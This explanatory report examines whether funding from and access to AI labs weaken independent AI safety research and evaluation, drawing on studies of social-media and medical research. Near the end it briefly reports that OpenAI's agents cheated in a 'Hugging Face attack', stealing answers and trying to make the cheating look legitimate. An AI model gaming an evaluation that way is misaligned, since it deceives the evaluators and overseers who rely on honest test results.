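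Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial motives and partly to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. Many safety researchers would dispute that these risks are unlikely, including Carlsmith, who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If people with similar worries founded both the labs and the groups that study them, the two would have similar agendas even if no money passed between them. A better study would follow individual researchers before and after they took a lab's money, but nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

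### Which researchers get support

The closest measurement comes from research on social media, where scholars also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study, has also criticized AI evaluators' funding.

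The study found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed one anywhere in the text. The definition is broad, since one author's earlier paper with a Google employee counts. But the study relied on public data, so it missed many gifts, shareholdings and consulting jobs.

Company support was highly concentrated. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie to a company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of support. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. If AI safety followed the same pattern, the typical researcher could be independent while most prominent researchers were not.

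Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and scarce in research on platform dynamics. This would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests already suited them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, explains why the second possibility matters. It describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose methods tend to give results it welcomes, without interfering in their work. The grants lead to publications and the publications lead to promotions, so these methods spread.

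Suppose ten safety groups have $1 million each. Five test whether Claude's safeguards work, and five study whether Anthropic should be allowed to train larger models. If a donor doubles the budgets of the first five, their share of the money rises from half to two thirds, even though nobody has changed their views or what they write.

Industry ties are also common in AI research, but their effect is unclear. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, though they do not claim that such a conflict is a problem in itself. Undisclosed conflicts are easier to criticise. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the 17 people who wrote a paper on basing AI policy on evidence had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including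 Meta.

The best evidence of selection by funders within AI safety concerns a foundation rather than a lab. Todd's estimates suggest that groups Good Ventures would not fund had few other sources of money, which shows how much one large funder's preferences can matter. The estimates do not show that donors who own shares in labs prefer groups that are lenient toward labs, and no study has compared the income of groups that want labs to stop with that of groups that don't.

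### What companies keep from publication

The labs' power over publication is much easier to document. OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms show that a company could suppress a finding, but proving that it had done so would take a leak or an unusually frank evaluator.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta staff members gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including those who used its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. The researchers also cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. They say Google fired her, while Google said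 she resigned.

A company can also influence a published result through study design. In one internal study, Meta used a lenient threshold for benefits to users' well-being, accepting results with a p-value below 0.1. In a collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US election, the researchers adjusted for having tested many outcomes at once. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who stopped using the platform, but the adjustment raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the team did not count the effect as significant.

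Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that this would have counted as an effect under Meta's lenient standard. Their criticism of the inconsistency is fair, but the adjustment is good practice when researchers test many outcomes, so the election study may have used the better method.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI companies' public research declined between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They think competition may be one reason. Their data covers AI research in general, so it can't show whether Google DeepMind held back safety findings.

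### Testimony about withheld criticism

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers how often they have softened or dropped a criticism of a lab. The evidence is a few personal accounts, the clearest of which is about FTX.

In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, published in May 2026, Abraham Rowe worries that people now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. Rowe does not accuse Anthropic of fraud and thinks the large sums expected from its staff will probably do good, but the prospect of that money brings back an unease Rowe felt in 2022. About six months before FTX collapsed that year, Rowe drafted a post about Carrick Flynn's congressional campaign, which Sam Bankman-Fried was backing heavily. Rowe thought the campaign was one bad news story away from ruining effective altruism's reputation, but never published the post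 and later regretted not publishing it.

This testimony is useful because Rowe gives the draft's title and quotes from it. But Rowe doesn't say the draft was held back for fear of losing money, and its subject was a political campaign rather than a lab's safety record. Rowe also published the second set of worries, which suggests that people can learn from having stayed silent before.

Readers of Rowe's post disagreed about whether money had corrupted anyone. One had mostly heard a different explanation from people who regretted their work on AI capabilities: they had known they disagreed with their company's leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. Another replied that intelligent people influenced by money would still have reasons that were hard to dismiss, so outsiders would rarely find clear evidence of that influence. Both could be right, and even an employee who stays for good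 reasons may say less in public than someone who has left.

The best evidence from within AI safety is METR's admission that wanting to keep companies cooperative affected how it wrote its Hugging Face report. The admission is about an actual report on a lab, and METR had no obvious reason to make it up.

An anonymous survey would be cheap and could add a lot to the evidence. Researchers could report whether they had removed a criticism of a lab from a draft in the past year, and why, and their answers could then be compared by whether they had ties to that lab. Some who had removed criticism might still deny it, so the survey would probably undercount them.

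### The size of the effect in medicine

Medicine has much better measurements of how company sponsorship affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

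Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would find that it worked, and about 67 would reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. Its estimate for findings about harm is too imprecise to use.

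The usual checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

More recent trials show a related pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Part of such a gap may not be due to bias, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug that already looks useless.

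The medical evidence is a good reason to examine more than the methods of AI safety research, because a sponsored study can use sound methods and still reach a conclusion that is too generous. METR's changes to emphasis and tone are of this kind, and a checklist of testing methods would not detect them.

The ratio of 1.27 does not carry over, for several reasons:

- A drug company nearly always wants the trial to show that its drug works. An AI lab may be embarrassed by a finding that its model is dangerously capable, or may welcome it as proof of the model's power.
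- Most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of the same drug are often similar enough to combine. AI evaluations vary much more, and a handful of organisations carry out most of the outside ones.
- The review covers studies that companies sponsored. Much of the money in AI safety comes from foundations or individual shareholders, whose influence could be weaker.
- Little of the medical evidence concerns basic science, which is closer to interpretability or theory. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of industry funding there, though it calls the available information "not reassuring".

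A comparable study of AI would need evaluators with and without ties to a lab to run the same test on the same model. OpenAI and Epoch AI each tested o3 on FrontierMath, but they used different versions of the model and different test conditions, so the gap between their scores can't measure bias.

### Can money weaken criticism if nobody misbehaves?

Some effective altruists argue that money earned at AI labs harms oversight of those labs even if nobody suppresses a finding. In their account, the movement made AI safety a priority, its members joined labs, and some of them became rich. Those members now fund groups that oversee the labs, often through advisers and funds that the movement built. A group that relies on this money becomes less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if Anthropic is behaving well and nobody asks the group to keep quiet. The same problem would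 arise if a drug company paid for the institute that evaluates its drugs, even if the drugs were good and the staff were honest.

The argument is a persuasive reason not to depend on a single source of money, because independence matters most when a lab does something badly wrong, and by then it may be too late to find other donors. It is much weaker evidence that money has already changed what people say, because it concerns what a group would do in a situation that may not have arisen.

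The argument also assumes that Anthropic's donors want similar things. The company has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and some of them may well give to its critics. Defenders of the argument answer that the donors only need to want similar things on average. They expect groups that recommend binding limits on AI development to grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. This is a fair test, but it is too early to apply it. METR's successful fundraising in 2026 is early evidence against a more specific forecast, that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic.

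### Critics with ties to the labs

Anthropic faced plenty of public criticism by late 2026. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of using its safety reputation to court investors while weakening its safety pledges, and concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed. Other signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who began leading the British institute's research in 2024.

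Many of the signatories never depended on Anthropic, so their signatures are weak evidence about the effect of its money. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories range from Nobel laureates to Beff Jezos, the online name of an entrepreneur who wants AI to advance faster. Another signatory co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Guidelight sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Bak-Coleman had singled it out as an example of evaluators' close ties to industry and its charities, because its chief executive used to work at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy. Those ties evidently did not keep Adler quiet about Anthropic. But Adler also used to work at OpenAI, so his remark is weak evidence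 of how freely Guidelight would criticise OpenAI.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants AI developers to compete on safety and remains true to its original vision.

METR depends on Anthropic for access and continues to criticise its work. In October 2026, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the dispute. On the day Anthropic listed, Moskovitz, whose charitable stake gains from a higher share price, called for the company to slow down.

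Calls for regulation are a weaker test of independence, since Amodei has proposed legislation himself. Crozier even treats warnings about AI from groups with Anthropic-linked backers as grounds for suspicion. A group shows more independence when it asks for something the company does not want. For example, the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing demanded a ban on having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

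Even strong examples of published criticism can't show how much criticism is missing. Suppose 20 groups that depend on a lab each find something damaging about it, but only five publish. Readers see five harsh reports and may conclude that dependence does no harm. They would see the same five reports if only five groups had found anything. Only someone who knew about the unpublished findings could tell the two situations apart. Evaluators could help by leaving their first drafts with a trusted third party, who could later compare them with the published reports.

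### Whether distance causes mistakes

Defenders of close ties can fairly reply that outsiders get things wrong. Strauss and colleagues, who want more independent research, acknowledge that outside researchers must work from press reports and limited chat logs, while companies have detailed records of how people use their models. An outsider could easily mistake a rare failure for a common one, or blame a model for a fault in the software around it.

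In the clearest real example, most press accounts misjudged the aim of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, and it took investigators with access to the transcripts to correct them. The correction mattered because an agent that tries to make its cheating look legitimate requires different safeguards from one that only steals answers.

There seems to be no documented case of an outside safety researcher making a serious error that a lab insider would have caught. Such errors may be common but undocumented, because often only the lab could recognise one, and it might prefer ignoring a mistaken paper to publishing the data that would correct it.

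Better access would reduce these mistakes, and under the European Commission's new powers it need not depend on a lab's goodwill.
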